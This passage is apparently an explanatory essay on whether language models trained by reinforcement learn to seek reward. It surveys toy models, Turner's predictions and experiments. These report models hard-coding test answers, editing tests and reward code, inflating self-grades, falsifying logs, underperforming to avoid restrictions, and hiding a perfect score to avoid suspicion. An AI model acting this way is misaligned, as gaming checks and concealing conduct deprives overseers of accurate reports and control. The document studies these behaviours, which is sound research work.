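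The second model would not meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, because it turns down reward offered without the task. Yet training on reward may have selected it, and it would have collected reward reliably until the test. The test could also miss an ordinary reward-seeker that suspects a trick. Developers who train models until the models pass may produce either models that distrust the test or models that care about deployment.

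This argument identifies which motivations deserve attention but gives no probabilities for them. Redwood Research says that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. One reason is that developers can tell a model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. A model that intends to follow instructions can then score nearly as well as one that pursues reward.

### Why variety might favour thinking about reward

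*Physics of RL*, a post of March 2026, tries to say when reward-seeking would win. It calls a model a reward-seeker if the model habitually reasons about wanting reward across many tasks and acts on that reasoning. Its toy model sorts every attempt at a task into those that contain such reasoning and those that don't. For a single task, there are three quantities:

- p is the probability that an attempt contains reasoning about reward.
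- S is the average reward of those attempts, the reward-seeking skill.
- L is the average reward of all other attempts, the local skill.

The expected reward is then

R = pS + (1 − p)L

The toy model makes each quantity a sigmoid of an adjustable number, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Call these numbers u for p, v for S and w for L. Following the gradient of R, with a and b setting how fast each skill can improve, gives

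du/dt = p(1 − p)(S − L)

dv/dt = a · p · S(1 − S)

dw/dt = b · (1 − p) · L(1 − L)

In the first equation, reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it earns more than working without such reasoning. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and more slowly as it nears perfection. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score.

Suppose a model starts with p = 0.1 per cent, S = 0.5, L = 0.1 and b = 1. Thinking about reward initially earns five times as much as the local skill, but the model practises the local skill in 999 of every 1,000 attempts. By the time L catches up with S, p has risen only from 0.1000 to 0.1004 per cent. L then exceeds S, and the model reasons about reward less often.

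On a single task, reward-seeking can still win if its advantage is large and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage if its own skill improves fast enough.

Variety changes the balance because reasoning about reward may carry over from one task to another. Suppose the model trains on N tasks like this one at once, and an update that makes such reasoning more common on one task does so equally on all of them, while local skills don't carry over at all. The right side of the first equation is then N times as large, and the third equation stays the same.

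If we hold S at 0.5 for simplicity, 1/p falls by about 3.6 × N before the local skill catches up, where N is the number of tasks. If 1/p starts at 1,000, it therefore takes about 280 tasks for reward-seeking to take over in time, or about 2,800 if 1/p starts at 10,000. Once reward-seeking dominates, the local skills get hardly any practice and stop improving.

In this example, if reward pursuit starts out ten times rarer, training needs ten times as many tasks to produce it, so the boundary between the two outcomes is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. *Physics of RL* finds a nearly straight boundary in its simulations, including some where tasks differ and skills carry over more between similar tasks. The simulations were scaled to make them comparable, so only the slopes are meaningful, not the numbers of tasks.

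The post itself calls some of the toy model's assumptions unrealistic:

- Every attempt either contains reasoning about reward or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- Learning to do a task without such reasoning does not help the attempts that use it.
- The effects of different tasks simply add up.

The post's conclusion about variety depends mainly on the further assumption that reasoning about reward earns more on average than other skills and carries over at least as well. If it earned no more than local skills and improved no faster, adding tasks wouldn't help it.

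The definition is also broader than Turner's. Under it, a model that works out what the grader will reward and then does the task well counts as a reward-seeker, even if it would never tamper with the grader. A reader commenting on the post separated two questions that the definition combines: whether the system plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as something it could change. The toy model doesn't address the second question, so it can't predict reward tampering.

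Some evidence suggests that equations this simple can describe real training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar equation to GRPO. The equation predicts that reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores within a group of attempts at the same task. With a single constant fitted on one training run, the predicted gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. This is a good fit, but it doesn't show whether the models pursue reward.

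The equation is of the replicator type, which biologists use to model competing populations. In a replicator equation, the log-odds of a behaviour rise at a rate that depends only on its advantage, whereas in the first equation above the rate also shrinks when the behaviour is rare. A behaviour that starts ten times rarer would therefore need a fixed number of extra tasks, instead of ten times as many tasks. If real training follows the replicator form, varied tasks could bring out a rare habit of thinking about reward much sooner than the toy model implies.

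### How the starting point decides

When two strategies earn the same reward, variety can't choose between them by their scores. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published a toy model in 2026 of how the outcome then depends on where the network starts. The network chooses among several strategies, and the average update to its preference for strategy i is proportional to

πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where πᵢ is the probability of the strategy, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. If two strategies have the same reward, the likelier one gets the larger update, which makes it likelier still.

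Suppose strategies A and B each earn 1, a third strategy earns 0, and the network starts with probabilities of 20, 10 and 70 per cent. By the time the third strategy has fallen to 1 per cent, A has about 92.5 per cent and B about 6.5 per cent. The ratio of A to B has risen from 2:1 to about 14:1, even though both earn the same reward. Geodesic proves that this ratio keeps rising for as long as training continues.

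The size of this effect also depends on the update rule. Under a pure replicator equation, training would keep A and B at their ratio of two to one rather than widen the gap. The starting point would still determine which is more common.

Geodesic applies the model to motives. A system can complete coding tasks either to help the user or to score well. The two motives produce the same actions in training but different ones elsewhere. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two have identical reward curves, so developers who watched only the reward could not tell the runs apart. Outside training, only the run that started mostly with the motive to help the user behaves well.

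Training can eventually favour a higher-reward strategy that the network rarely tries at first. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work receives an average reward of 0.8 and cheating receives 1. Suppose the network starts by working honestly on 20 per cent of attempts, cheating on 1 per cent and failing on the rest. The first update to honest work is about 15 times as large as the update to cheating, because the network tries honest work far more often. Once the network works honestly on nearly every attempt, the reward for honest work is no better than average, but the reward for cheating is still above average, so further training favours cheating.

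Real updates use a limited sample of attempts, so chance adds to the uncertainty. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point often ended with different strategies, depending on what the network happened to try first. Larger batches and smaller steps made the results more similar.

The model has only one task, so it leaves out the transfer between tasks that produces the result in *Physics of RL*. The two results are compatible, because varied training can strengthen a rare habit of pursuing reward if that habit earns more reward. When several motives earn the same amount, the starting point determines which one the system ends up with.

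Reinforcement learning of a language model starts from what the model learned in earlier training on text and examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports experiments in which reinforcement learning mostly selected and strengthened strategies already present in that earlier data. The models also learned to use different strategies for different problems. This complicates both toy models, because a network might pursue reward on some tasks and follow ordinary habits on others. The Beam report likewise cites industry findings that most behaviour relevant to safety is in place before reinforcement learning begins.

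### Whether aiming at reward saves any learning

A reader of Redwood Research's essay questioned whether a goal is likely to emerge from training just because it is simple. Aiming at reward is something extra for the network to learn, so it must replace more learning than it adds. If its only effect is to make the network try to do well on tests, the network could learn that directly, with less to learn overall. A commenter on *Physics of RL* asked for a penalty in the toy model for the same reason. If reward-seeking still relies on a separate skill for every task, training would not favour adding it.

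Training on a variety of tasks favours reward-seeking only if a system that already aims at reward needs less training to learn each new task. Suppose learning a task from scratch takes 50 units of training, and learning to aim at reward takes 200. If aiming at reward reduces the training needed for each task to 20 units, the reward-seeking system needs less training in total once there are seven or more tasks. If each task still takes 50 units, the reward-seeking system needs 200 more units in total, however many tasks there are.

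Whether training produces a system that pursues reward depends largely on the graders. A coding model can often read the tests that will score its work, so it could learn one general habit of reading and satisfying tests instead of many habits fitted to particular ones. But the rubbish robot can't read its camera's flaws. It would have to discover the shaded edge by trial and error, and pursuing reward would help it little.

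One reply to the objection is that aiming at reward could help a system learn faster even if the final policy is no simpler. A model that reasons about its grader may try better strategies sooner and apply what it learns to other tasks. The commenter who made this point also accepted that aiming at reward could slow learning, because a habit suited to one kind of task may lead the system to the best strategy more readily than a general aim of scoring well.

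A language model may also need little training to aim at reward, because its pretraining text already discusses reward and graders. But that text contains even more about how to write code and answer questions, which makes those tasks easier to learn directly. Penalties on long answers also discourage aiming at reward, because reasoning about reward adds length. *Physics of RL* leaves such penalties out.

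The post proposes experiments that could measure some of these disadvantages. Researchers would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, and train a language model to reason that way often enough for reinforcement learning to affect it. They would then train the model on each task alone and on mixtures of tasks, and measure how well this reasoning and ordinary skills carry over to tasks left out of training. If reasoning about reward carried over no better than ordinary skills and improved no faster, there would be little reason to expect more varied training to produce reward-seekers.

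## Do language models trained by reinforcement seek reward?

Developers now train language models by reinforcement on large and varied collections of tasks, many of them coding problems scored by automatic tests. Some of the resulting models cheat, for example by writing a program that just returns the answer each test expects, or by editing the tests so that anything passes. Researchers disagree about whether such a model is pursuing reward or has only learned an unintended way of completing its tasks.

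### How to read a model that cheats

Turner drafted a post conceding that the cheating contradicted part of his 2022 prediction, then decided that the prediction had never covered this kind of behaviour. In December 2025 he argued that researchers had observed basically pure specification gaming. A model that hard-codes answers has found an unintended way to satisfy the tests, whereas he had denied only that trained systems would mainly pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

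Turner blames the confusion on the phrase "reward hacking". Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 both for gaming a specification and for taking control of the reward, so evidence of the first can be mistaken for evidence of the second. He thinks that if people had said that models game specifications a lot, few would have concluded that his essay was wrong. He is right that hard-coded answers don't refute him, but they don't support him either, because a model that pursued reward might also hard-code answers.

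Broader claims are ambiguous in the same way. Çağatan and Zhao conclude from their gridworld experiments that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimising imperfect objectives with capable models. This claim is about what training produces, and Turner and Branwen could both accept it.

Branwen holds that language models seek reward, as people do, and that this is why Anthropic's Claude models cheat. When another commenter asked him for theorems or papers, the discussion turned to his earlier argument that model-free training can produce a system that optimises reward. The bandit experiments support that argument but don't show that any particular language model optimises reward.

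A commenter on Turner's post took a position between the two. In this view, a model such as OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, has a drive to count as having solved the task. It probably wouldn't take control of its reward if it could, and the drive may not extend beyond certain kinds of coding. But "the task" here is closer to what earns reward than to what people want, since tampering with the test code can count as solving it. The commenter expected a stronger version of this drive to be dangerous for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimiser.

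Another reader raised a case that is hard to classify, in which a model that had to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it always returned 0. This looks like tampering with the measurement, but someone replied that the timer is like a camera, which supplies an input to the reward function but is not part of it. The same question arises when the rubbish robot tapes a photograph over its lens. Anyone who counts cases of tampering in language models therefore has to decide first what counts as part of the grader.

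### What a model knows before reinforcement begins

Turner withdrew one of his arguments because language models are trained on text about reward before they receive any. He gives two other reasons why he now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining text contains the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and a model that identifies itself as a clever AI may imitate the stereotype. Developers could also probably create a reward optimiser on purpose, by instructing a model to complete tasks for the sake of a numerical reward and then training it on the results with the instruction removed.

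Models that know about reward differ in how readily they cheat. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Each problem also had a secure checker, so the researchers could compare the score a program received with the score it deserved. They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement, and tried many variations. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheating was genuine attempts at the problem with bugs that the exploitable checker missed.

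EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on another 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b each found about 35 per cent of them. When it didn't ask, gpt-oss-20b still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5 per cent. The two models were about equally able to cheat, but gpt-oss-20b did so more readily, presumably because of differences in their earlier training. This fits the toy models in which the starting point decides the outcome.

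Training a model to follow rules before reinforcement might give it a better starting point. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution of five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained it by reinforcement on coding environments in which it could cheat. The test problems came with tests that contradicted the task, so a program could pass only by cheating.

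On one set of these problems, the cheating rate of the original gpt-oss-20b rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. But they cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the coding environments. This suggests they learned habits tied to a kind of task more than a general pursuit of reward, although a model could also pursue reward only when it is coding.

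### When a model can reach its reward

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested directly for tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to code that computed its reward, access it had not had in training.

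Turner counts 8 trials out of about 33,000 in which the model changed that code. Anthropic reported 45 out of 32,768, which is still only about one in 730. In 7 of those 45, the model also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model not trained on the preparatory tasks never tampered with the code in 100,000 trials.

Turner takes the result as support for his view, and it does show that a model trained to game its tasks will not necessarily tamper with its reward whenever it can. But the experiment used a model from 2024 and a short series of tasks, and Turner points out that it tested only for tampering. A model that chose every action because it expected reward would still have passed if it never edited the code.

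In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) gave models control of their reward. They used REINFORCE to train Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: summarising news articles, classifying film reviews and doing single-digit arithmetic. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and the grade became its reward. In a second, the model still graded itself, but an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In a third, it gave no grade.

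A model with an accuracy of 0.2 that graded itself accurately would average a grade of 0.2, so giving itself 1 every time earns 0.8 more per answer. On the summaries, the Llama model whose grades set its reward soon earned about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The model with no self-grading reached about 0.20 on both reward and accuracy. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Ordinary overconfidence therefore accounted for more than half of the inflation, and control of the reward added the rest.

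This is a clear case of training producing control over the reward, but weak evidence of a motive. The prompt was the same whether or not the grade counted, so a model could learn what its grade did only through the updates. REINFORCE strengthens the habit of writing a high number just as it strengthens any other rewarded action. Once the model always writes 1, the baseline b rises towards 1, so G − b falls to about 0 and the updates stop changing anything, including the quality of the summaries.

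The models could also get the reward without giving up the task. Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as separate sources of reward, but in this condition good work earned no reward. Mistral may simply have kept a skill that the training did nothing to weaken.

### Learning to think about cheating

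Turner's account of reinforcement predicts that the reasoning behind an answer matters as well as the answer itself. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), whom Turner mentored, tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of them wrong. In the prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing a special case for the wrong one, and it cheated in 28 per cent of its answers.

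The researchers kept only honest solutions, 146 of them, and checked many by hand for cheats that the automatic judge had missed. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions but left out the prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training, even though it had learned only from honest answers. When they kept the prompt in the training data, cheating fell.

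The model's reasoning before its honest answers helps to explain this. It mentioned the tests in half of these cases, said it intended to pass them in 32 per cent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 per cent. The model had learned to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to. In one example, it noticed that a test gave the wrong answer for the minimum of three numbers, considered working around the error, and then wrote the correct function anyway.

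Turner calls the result a win for his view that training strengthens the computations that lead to reward. Commenters accepted the experiment but questioned the inference. Training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more common, but it's less clear that it strengthens the same computation inside the network, since an update could make the same words more likely through a different computation. The researchers also used supervised training on selected answers instead of reinforcement, and they didn't test training on the answers alone.

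The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In those two models, learning from honest answers apparently outweighed learning to think about the tests. If the main result holds more widely, a perfect grader would not be enough to keep a model from becoming preoccupied with it.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the answers exploited the scoring method described in the prompt. The tasks were short, such as writing a thank-you note that earned points for phrases such as "grateful". After supervised training on more than a thousand of these examples, models also chose less knowledgeable graders when they could, and wrote reward functions that gave the models the highest score.

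Those choices come closer to pursuing reward than hard-coding a test does, since a lenient grader is useful on any task. But the researchers had used demonstrations to teach the models to exploit scoring. The result shows how broadly models can generalise from such demonstrations, but it is little evidence of whether reinforcement would teach the same behaviour.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment with reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding problems, and sometimes attempted sabotage.

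One explanation is that the model came to treat the grader's approval as a goal distinct from the task. Another is that it took its own cheating as a sign that it was the kind of AI that misbehaves. When the model was told in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less elsewhere, which fits the second explanation. The reward was the same in both cases, so reward alone can't explain the difference. Later studies found that even with this remedy, the bad behaviour can return in particular contexts.

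### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3 increasingly reasoned about how some process outside the scenario might score or watch it, which the researchers call metagaming. The increase occurred during the part of its reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model noticed that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The model also searched its files for a grader more often. Longer reasoning didn't account for the change, because metagaming increased even in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

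In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. As training went on, it reasoned more about evaluation in this test. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment, and this reasoning didn't increase. The reasoning therefore depended on the incentive and wasn't just a phrase the model had picked up.

Later training, which included safety training, had mixed effects:

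| Test | Answers with metagaming, late checkpoint | Answers with metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. OpenAI says the steep fall in the first row could mean that the model had learned to act well for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

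There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The sceptical essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* re-examines the published transcripts in which metagaming had "supposedly" occurred. OpenAI's researchers say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and that successful cheating remained very rare in this part of training. They ran some of the tests from Anthropic's November 2025 study and found no misaligned behaviour. Evidently, a model can reason a great deal about its grader without showing the broader misconduct that Anthropic saw.

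### Does the model act for the grader?

A contrastive test that Højmark and colleagues announced in July 2026 provides better evidence. It changes what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and a rival authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set swaps the two preferences.

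The documents include a rival authority because, in early trials with documents about only one authority, models inferred that the others shared its preferences. A model that adopted the grader's preferred style might therefore have been trying to please users. Stating in the documents that users want the opposite rules out that explanation.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports a test of honesty on an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke it.

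| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded completion, and for the late checkpoint they were nearly 70 times as high. The pattern was similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

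These results are evidence against the view that the late checkpoint's only goal was to finish its task. A model with that goal would have broken its promise regardless of the grader's preferences. The results are also evidence against the view that the checkpoint was following its developers' wishes, since it did roughly the opposite of what the leadership wanted according to the documents.

In the broader results, too, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless matters of programming style, across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests. Its choices changed comparatively little over training when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another. The change was therefore specific to the grader, not a growing willingness to obey any authority in the documents.

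The researchers also tested two models that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research trained them by reinforcement on coding tasks. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, so gpt-oss-120b at least seems to have learned something more general than how to edit a test file.

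To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the company's leadership and one to please users. The test mostly identified the right target, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. This may be because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. The test also needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so a model that showed no effect might still be pursuing reward.

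The evidence about training over time comes from a single run, on a model that had not yet had safety training. The documents may also have changed more than beliefs about the grader. Both sets made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they made honesty more salient. The late checkpoint's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the gap came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint may already have acted as though its grader rewarded completion.

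A simpler experiment gives some independent support. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026), the model is asked for one kind of number, but the prompt includes a hint that another kind will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so even when the hint was in an obscure programming language that it had to decode by reasoning alone. It followed the hint less often when told that using it would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did, but neither warning stopped it completely.

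The released o3 followed the hint less, so later training evidently weakened the tendency or hid it. This limits how much we can infer from the late checkpoint about the models people use.

### Signs in more recent models

Developers have begun to report signs of the same tendency in newer models, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* collects several of these reports. According to Anthropic, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

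The evidence on Claude Fable 5 goes further because it includes an intervention. The network represented environments that were easy to cheat differently from those that were hard to cheat, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the network's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had helped it earn reward. But this doesn't show that the network mainly seeks reward, just as a student who does better in exams by thinking about the examiner may still care mostly about the subject.

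Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A system that wanted only the highest score on that task would have submitted the correct answers. But a system that expected to lose reward if caught might hold back, and so might one that cared about keeping its access or being deployed.

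METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. In August 2026, METR also concluded that the OpenAI agents which broke into Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. One would expect a reward-seeker to be interested in the scorer, but also a system that needs the score for something else.

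### What a written thought about reward can mean

Reasoning models often write sentences such as "To get higher reward, I should do X". It's tempting to treat this as a confession. Turner lists four things that the sentence could reflect:

- **Loose language.** The model uses "reward" to mean doing well.
- **Imitation.** It repeats the way AI systems talk about reward in its training text.
- **A means to an end.** It wants reward because reward helps it achieve something else.
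- **An end in itself.** It values reward for its own sake, which is the motive that Turner argued training would not make primary.

The contrastive test helps with the first of these, because if "reward" meant only doing well, documents about an eccentric grader shouldn't make a model ignore what users and developers want. The test helps less with imitation, because a model imitating a reward-seeking AI would also follow the grader. The test can't distinguish between the last two possibilities.

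People who have studied the o3 transcripts disagree about those last two motives. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that using the hint so blatantly shows that the model seeks reward on the current episode, because a schemer, which earns reward to gain influence later, would hide its misalignment. A researcher on the project replied that nobody can tell. The model had not yet received any safety training, so nothing had taught it that getting caught would have bad consequences. Its reasoning also involved layers of guesses about what the testers wanted it to think.

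The researcher described how a motive might disappear from the transcripts. Early in training, a model might seek reward for the sake of some distant goal. This might work so well that the model no longer needs to think about the goal, and later transcripts would then mention only reward. Transcripts may also contain an explanation that the model produced only after it had settled on an action.

Khursheed and colleagues found signs of such rationalising in a second experiment, in which they rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics. The original gpt-oss-20b preceded 34 per cent of its harmful answers with an argument that its rules didn't apply, compared with 92 per cent for models that had first learned the constitution. Both kinds of model ended up giving harmful answers about equally often, so the constitution had changed the models' written reasons far more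 than their behaviour.

A model's silence about being tested isn't reliable evidence either. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models very rarely say that they may be in a test, and treats the figure as a lower bound on how often they recognise one. A model can also act well for the wrong reason. An alternative version of the contrastive test stated the rival preferences in the prompt. In one transcript, the model chose what users wanted because it thought that graders would reward this, so a count of its choices would have recorded it as loyal to users. The main version teaches the preferences through documents partly to avoid this problem.

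### Turner's predictions

In December 2025, Turner made two predictions and stated what would prove him wrong. The first is that nobody will publish a result showing that reinforcement has produced a reward optimiser. A peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major AI company or a credible replication would count if the system it described met all three of his conditions. Given a clear choice, the system must take reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across diverse tasks. This behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing a stored value or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

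No result published by early October 2026 appears to meet all three conditions. The strongest candidates fail in different places:

| Result | More than 70% for reward over the task | Standard reinforcement learning | Tries to influence the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | No, about 0.1% of trials involved tampering | Doubtful, since the tasks led up to tampering | Yes, in those trials |
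| Africa and Ting | Not tested | Yes, but in an artificial setting | Yes, by inflating grades |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | Not tested in this form | No, the models learned from demonstrations | Yes, by writing generous reward functions |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Not tested, because the rewarded choice also completed the task | Yes, before the researchers added the documents | Not in the honesty test |
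| Redwood Research's gpt-oss-120b | Not tested across diverse tasks | Arguable, since the aim was to produce a cheater | Arguable, since it edited test files |

Redwood Research's model may come closest to seeking reward. It learned by reinforcement, edited the test files that scored its tasks instead of doing the work, and made choices that followed its beliefs about the grader in evaluations it had not trained on. Turner could argue that editing a test is another way of gaming a coding task, and his critics could reply that the tests compute the reward. To settle the matter, researchers would have to let the model choose between leaving a task undone for full reward and finishing it for none, on many tasks besides coding.

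The third condition also makes the prediction narrower than the claim it is meant to test. A model that ignored its users and did whatever its grader rewarded, but never tampered with the grader, would not contradict the prediction. Yet it would be strong evidence against his view that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward. The late o3 checkpoint is a partial example of such a model, at least on the tasks researchers tried.

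The second prediction concerns where such behaviour would come from. It fails only if the first one does, and if at least one further condition holds:

- Researchers reproduce the result in a model that has never read about AI, including descriptions of reinforcement learning and reward hacking.
- The behaviour persists after they remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI from the model, by a method that earlier work has shown to be reliable.
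- A credible analysis shows that the behaviour arose from reinforcement learning alone, and not from imitation of what a misaligned AI would do.

Every language model in the experiments above was trained on human text, and people have written about reward-seeking machines for decades. None of the experiments removed the influence of that writing, so even a clear case of tampering by one of these models would not settle the second prediction.
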